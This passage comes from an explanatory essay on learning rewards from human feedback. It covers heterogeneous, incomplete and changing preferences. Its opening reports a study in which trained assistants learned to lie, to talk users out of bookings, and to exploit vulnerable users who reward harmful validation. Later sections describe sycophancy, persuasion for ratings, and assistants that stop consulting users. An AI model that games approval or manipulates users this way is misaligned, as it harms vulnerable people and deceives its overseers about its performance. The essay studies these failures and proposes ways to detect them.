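Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. A language model judged each conversation, and the researchers discarded the harmful ones or, in one version, used them as bad examples. This often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by suggesting that someone worried about subtitles try a shorter film before buying a festival pass. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful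 examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

These results depend on how the simulated users behaved. The researchers instructed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful validation, and in some tasks a harmful choice always led to a good experience. Real people's reactions are more varied, and someone who receives terrible advice may complain or leave. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, and training on longer ones was unstable. The study provides good evidence that training can teach an assistant to find and exploit a small group of users if it can identify them and they reliably reward harm, but it does not estimate how many real users fit that description.

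Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users because of cost and ethical problems. They cite a separate study with human evaluators that found similar effects in less serious situations. They also expect user approval to be easier to exploit than approval from paid raters, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it.

### Signs to watch for

The clearest warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. For sycophancy, the independent measure could be accuracy on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. It should not depend on the same raters or buttons as the reward, as the A/B test before the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. Developers can save several versions during training and compare them on both measures. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward because they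 expected developers to choose it in practice. In the first table, a developer who instead chose the version with the highest accuracy would stop at a strength of 1.

Developers who use the independent measure to choose among many versions are optimising for it too. They should keep another set of questions, ideally with different kinds of false claims, for a final check.

Another warning sign is a gain that comes from only a few users. In the example with 2% vulnerable users, the average rating rises by 0.08 because those users' ratings rise by four points and nobody else's change. The average could rise by the same amount if everyone were slightly happier. To tell the difference, developers can look at how ratings changed for different groups of users and read conversations from those with the largest gains. Some of these gains will be harmless, since a new feature may be useful to only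 a few people.

Developers can also give the assistant the same message with different notes about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with Mateo. The assistant's tone may reasonably change, but its advice about skipping a prescribed medicine should not depend on how easily the user is persuaded. This test reveals only the effects of details that developers think to vary, and few would think to vary a user's favourite colour, so they also need to examine real conversations, including the highest-rated ones.

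## Users who disagree, are undecided or change

A fitted reward gives each response one number, as if a single person with settled tastes had supplied all the feedback. Real feedback comes from people who want different things, sometimes can't say which of two things they want, and may change their minds later, partly because of the system itself. A Bradley–Terry model can be fitted to such feedback without any error message, so developers have to check for these problems themselves.

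### What a 60–40 split hides

Suppose many people each see a short and a long answer to the same question, and 60% choose the short one. The fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If each person chooses only once, the same data could come from a population where everyone leans slightly towards short answers and would choose one 60% of the time, or from one where 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want long ones.

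In the second case, suppose a short answer is worth 1 to each person in the 60% majority, who saves a little reading, and −10 to each person in the 40% minority, who needed the missing detail. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, but the reward is still higher for short answers because each choice counts once, however much the person cares.

This assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. If they choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the majority picks the short answer only 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. The short answer's share of all choices falls to 44%, and the reward correctly favours long answers. People's inconsistency therefore carries only a little information about how much they care, since the share would still be 44% if the minority lost 5 instead of 10.

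Training then enlarges the majority's lead. If the original model gives short answers half the time, a reward difference of 0.41 raises that share to 84% at a training strength of 4 and 98% at 10. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this narrowing "preference collapse".

### A fitted reward counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the feedback. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts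 those who need the money.

They proved that with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative:

BC(a) = the average of P(a preferred to b) over the alternatives b.

At the best fit, no change to r(a) can reduce the loss, so the model's predicted win rate for a, averaged over the alternatives, must equal the actual one. The predicted win rate rises with r(a), so responses with higher actual win rates get higher rewards. This proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score.

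Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how the Borda count can differ from the average reward. Three equally common types of reader want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
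| Win rate if people always choose what they prefer | 42% | 67% | 42% |
| Win rate with Bradley–Terry noise | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The fitted reward ranks the medium summary first, although that summary has the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. It could also be a reasonable compromise, since the medium summary is the only one that gives every reader something. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that divide them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

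A more serious objection is that the ranking depends on which responses the developer sampled. In another example, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The fitted reward ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sample, but below it if the third makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not help. A language model that often rewords the same answer can shift the ranking in this way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

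Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose three raters rank responses X, Y, Z in that order and two rank them Y, X, Z. A response earns one point each time a rater places it above another response, so X gets 8 points and Y gets 7. If the two raters who prefer Y falsely rank X last, X drops to 6 and Y wins with 7.

Practical reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they can't give every response its own score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. The weights that best fit all the other comparisons may get that pair wrong.

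### Asking the same person twice

A developer cannot, in general, learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who always choose what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice.

Knowing which choices came from the same person makes it much easier to distinguish a slight preference shared by everyone from a split between fixed groups. In the 60–40 example, the developer could ask everyone about two different pairs of short and long responses. People would choose the same length both times in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases if everyone leans slightly towards short, but in all cases if there are two fixed groups. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify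 the whole mix of types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking about three responses at a time, which also yields several linked choices from one person.

Shirali and colleagues use paired answers to estimate how much people disagree about each comparison, and add an approximate correction for this to DPO. They also study a much richer dataset where every type of user judges every pair. Even there, a method that trains the policy directly must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree if it is to find the right answer with unlimited data. They conclude that using all the data requires separate reward models for different users, which take more compute to train and more space to store.

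Once a developer knows the groups, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. A rule such as "help the worst-off user" fails because adding 5 to all of one person's rewards fits the comparisons equally well but can change who is worst off. Equal weights, the obvious choice, can still give some people more influence. If the model assumes the same noise for everyone, a careful rater who never makes mistakes will seem to have stronger preferences than a hurried one, and will count for more.

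### Rewards that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that 60% of people love and 40% hate wins about 60% of its comparisons against both mediocre and terrible alternatives. The model can explain such a flat record only with a large σ. A single pair isn't enough, because a 60% win rate fits any difference in means that is about a quarter of the combined spread.

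The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without labelling which standard each rater had used. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the model's results revealed the conflict. The researchers then tried scoring responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted range, so that a response had to do well by nearly every standard.

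| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response to a trick prompt | Picks the more helpful response to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

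The benefit came from the cautious scoring, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by the mean. Cautious scoring suits harmful requests but could backfire with the Pell Grant. Suppose that when the chatbot gives information about the grant, 80% of users lose 1 point and the other 20% gain 10. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so a normal curve puts the 1st percentile at about −9, although nobody loses more than 1. The chatbot would avoid the subject because the large gains for a few users increase the standard deviation, which lowers the estimated 1st percentile. A model that learns the full shape of the distribution could avoid this mistake.

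If the system can recognise its users, it doesn't have to settle their disagreement. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden description of each user and give it to both the reward model and the policy. Other methods assume that people share a few basic rewards and differ only in how they weigh them:

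r_user = w₁r₁ + … + w_kr_k.

The system then needs to learn only k weights for each new user. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learned both the shared rewards and each person's weights in simulations of firefighting and route choice. The weights have names such as safety or speed, so users could check and correct them. But in the app-screen study by Peng and colleagues, eight answers per person hardly improved predictions, which suggests that personal models may need more data than people will give. Personal models may also reinforce users' existing views, as Halpern and colleagues warn, and an assistant that identifies users who are easy to persuade can learn to exploit them.

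Personal rewards don't help when one action affects several people, such as two users sharing a sofa who disagree about noise. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies on the Pareto front, but somebody still has to choose among those policies.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy without fitting a reward. The policy's responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. Suppose a third of users rank three summaries short, medium, long, another third rank them medium, long, short, and the rest rank them long, short, medium. Two thirds then prefer short to medium, two thirds medium to long, and two thirds long to short. For each summary, a majority prefers one of the others, so the policy gives each one a third of the time. Halpern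 and colleagues report that when people choose very consistently, no method using one anonymous comparison per person has a better worst-case guarantee for average welfare. The guarantee is still weak, because such comparisons contain so little information about how strongly people hold their preferences.

Another option is to fit a small set of rewards that together reproduce the 60–40 split, and pick one at random for each conversation. Some answers are then still long, but users get the length they want only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if every answer is short. Asking users which length they want would match their preference much more often than either method.

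### Options a user cannot compare

A user may be unable to choose between a teaching job and a nursing job. If the user values the jobs equally, a small pay rise for the teaching job should make the user prefer it. If it doesn't, the user cannot rank the jobs, even as equals. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a preferential gap. Such gaps violate completeness, the first of the five conditions for representing a goal with one reward.

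Forced choices hide the gap. Suppose the user picks between teaching and nursing at random, with or without the pay rise, but picks the better-paid teaching job over the ordinary one 95% of the time. Fitting one reward to equal numbers of these comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Actual choices of the first job | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid teaching or ordinary teaching | 95% | 79% |
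| Better-paid teaching or nursing | 50% | 66% |
| Nursing or ordinary teaching | 50% | 66% |

The fit places nursing between the two teaching jobs. An assistant trained heavily on this reward would always recommend the better-paid teaching job over nursing, although the user has no such preference. An "about equal" button would not prevent this, because recording a tie as half a win for each side produces the same numbers. The interface would need a separate "I can't compare these" answer or a follow-up question about the pay rise.

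Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing undecided users to choose makes them look irrational, because someone who chooses at random will sometimes reverse their choice. An assistant has less reason to consult a user who seems irrational. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Asking a user who always knows the answer is worth 6, because the user will block the action if it is bad. Asking a user who approves or blocks the action with equal probability is worth only 1. An assistant that mistakes indecision for randomness might therefore stop asking, even when the user has a clear view.

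Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model, an assistant always defers to a fully rational user. When the user is not fully rational, the assistant stays under the user's control only if it represents its uncertainty about what the user wants. They conclude that assistants should also be able to represent incomplete preferences.

An assistant can represent an undecided user with several rewards and count one option as better than another only if every reward scores it higher. Suppose one reward scores teaching 8 and nursing 5, while another scores them 4 and 7. A pay rise adds 0.1 to both scores for teaching. Both rewards then score the better-paid teaching job above the ordinary one, but one still scores teaching above nursing and the other scores it below, so the assistant should not rank the two careers.

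A traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that people who have them can trade themselves into a loss. Someone might swap the better-paid teaching job for the nursing job, since neither is better, then swap that for the ordinary teaching job, which pays less. Tan and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they already turned down. This requires memory, as do several of the repairs for goals that depend on the past.

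A more practical objection is that the assistant has to act even when the user is undecided. A self-driving car at a junction can't wait for its passenger to reflect on speed and comfort, and waiting has consequences too. Some reward would make the car's choice the best one, as is true of any fixed policy, but that reward would describe the car's behaviour, not the passenger's wishes. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still firmly prefer that the assistant not choose for them.

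Asking helps when the user has a view and the decision can wait. If the user has no view yet, the assistant can explain what each job would be like and leave both options open. It should vary which job it mentions first, since a fixed order could steer thousands of undecided users the same way. For small, reversible choices such as the next song, it can pick one at random, because a question would annoy people more than the wrong song would.

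### Preferences that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies users whose preferences change over time, possibly because of the system. It models the user as having a changing internal state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The same event can have a different reward R_θ in each state, and the system's actions affect which state comes next. Adding θ to the system's memory lets it predict these changes, but doesn't settle which state's rewards should count.

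Suppose a video service plans two evenings of viewing for a user. Documentaries don't change the user's tastes, but one evening of talent shows or conspiracy videos makes the user a fan of them. The service can score both evenings by the user's initial preferences, both by their final preferences, or each by the preferences they have that evening.

| Plan | Rating per evening before any change | Rating per evening afterwards | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by final preferences |
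|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 5 | 5 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Talent shows | 3 | 9 | 6 | **12** | 18 |
| Conspiracy videos | −4 | 10 | −8 | 6 | **20** |

The standards lead to different plans, and Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods implicitly adopt one of them. Recommenders that add up clicks come closest to using current preferences, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Training a chatbot on ratings of its finished responses comes closest to using final preferences, so it can reward the chatbot for persuading or flattering the rater.

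The standard of current preferences also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Talent shows and conspiracy videos tie at 66 points over eight evenings, but the conspiracy videos win over nine. A short horizon would prevent this, but it can encourage other harmful influence, such as clickbait, which gets an immediate click but makes the user trust the service less afterward. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

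If a system is judged by the user's initial preferences, it gains nothing by making the user easier to please, but it can lock people into those preferences. A service that learns its reward while the user likes conspiracy videos will keep showing them, and if the user's tastes change, it will try to change them back. A system that follows initial preferences can also change people. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An assistant that follows his initial wish will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

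They compare eight standards and find that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. One of the more cautious standards accepts a plan only if every version of the user that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out the conspiracy videos, which the initial user rates at −4. But it also rules out the documentaries if the conspiracy fan the service could create would rate them below 0. In many cases, doing nothing is the only plan that passes.

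Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this criterion will often recommend inaction, and that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. Schools and therapists, for example, deliberately change what people want. Kanwal and Tran draw on psychological research that suggests people often form preferences while choosing, rather than having them beforehand. People judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. After a choice, they tend to value what they chose more, especially if their preference was weak. A forced comparison between teaching and nursing could therefore create the preference it was meant to measure.

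Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve a person's estimated well-being, but only within limits on how it changes that person. One limit caps the conflict between layers of preference, such as a wish to scroll tonight and a commitment to sleep well:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where Dₜ is the disagreement between the layers at time t and ε is the amount allowed. Another caps how much the person would regret the whole experience when looking back.

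Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch without experiments, and someone still has to measure D and choose ε. The limit on regret also uses final preferences, so the conspiracy videos would pass it easily. Kanwal and Tran want further protection against manipulation and false beliefs, and blocking the videos would depend mostly on that protection.

A designer can ask people how they want the system to handle their future requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food and then asks it to order a burger. If the assistant had first asked what should happen when she changed her mind, she might have chosen a one-day delay or a monthly review. Asking early gives her a say before either she or the assistant has a reason to bend the rule, though it doesn't prove whether her earlier or later preference is right. A video service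 could also give some volunteers an unpersonalised feed to estimate how much tastes change without its recommendations.

### Should norms replace preferences?

Tan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that preferences are the wrong target. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People build preferences from their reasons and values, and a system that doesn't know these can't reliably predict what they would want in a new situation. Preferences can also be incomplete, adapt to bad circumstances or require harming others. In such cases, a system that aims only to satisfy preferences has no basis for deciding which to follow.

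They propose that a system should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, in their account, doesn't presume to know what its user wants, stays neutral on hard choices, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. It would explain the two careers without picking one, and would not make anyone a fan of conspiracy theories to raise its ratings.

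Norms also change how developers should treat majority preferences. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Counting those answers would favour copying, but a fair agreement might let the copyright holders veto it.

They argue that developers already train on norms to some extent, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. On this view, raters' choices are evidence about a shared standard, and a rater who rewards flattery has made a mistake that developers should correct. Under a pure preference standard, the flattering response would count as a success.

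Norms don't remove the earlier problems, because developers have to learn what "helpful" means from somebody, and people disagree about that too. If 60% of raters think a helpful answer is short, the fitted reward has the same difference of 0.41 as before. Written principles have the same difficulty because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a chatbot's constitution is itself made by combining people's views. Training then needs a score for how well each response follows the norms, and a rule for cases where honesty and kindness conflict. Norms can also change, and a widely used assistant may help change them.

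Preferences also protect users from whoever writes the norms. A company could decide that a good assistant recommends its products, or that adults shouldn't read about certain subjects, and a user's objection would then count as a mistake. Most of what an assistant needs to know, such as whether the drinks robot's user wants tea, isn't a matter of norms.

Tan and colleagues accept much of this. They say their assistant would still learn each user's preferences, and a single reward is reasonable for narrow tasks where people will trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to follow norms or preferences when the two conflict. The case for following norms is stronger when a choice affects other people, the user is undecided, or the system could change what the user wants. For most everyday requests, the user's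 preference should decide.

The two people on the sofa may never agree on how many points the robot should lose for a noisy step. They might agree more easily that it must be quiet after the child's bedtime and may hurry before then. The designer would still have to ask them what counts as quiet, and give the robot a score for it.
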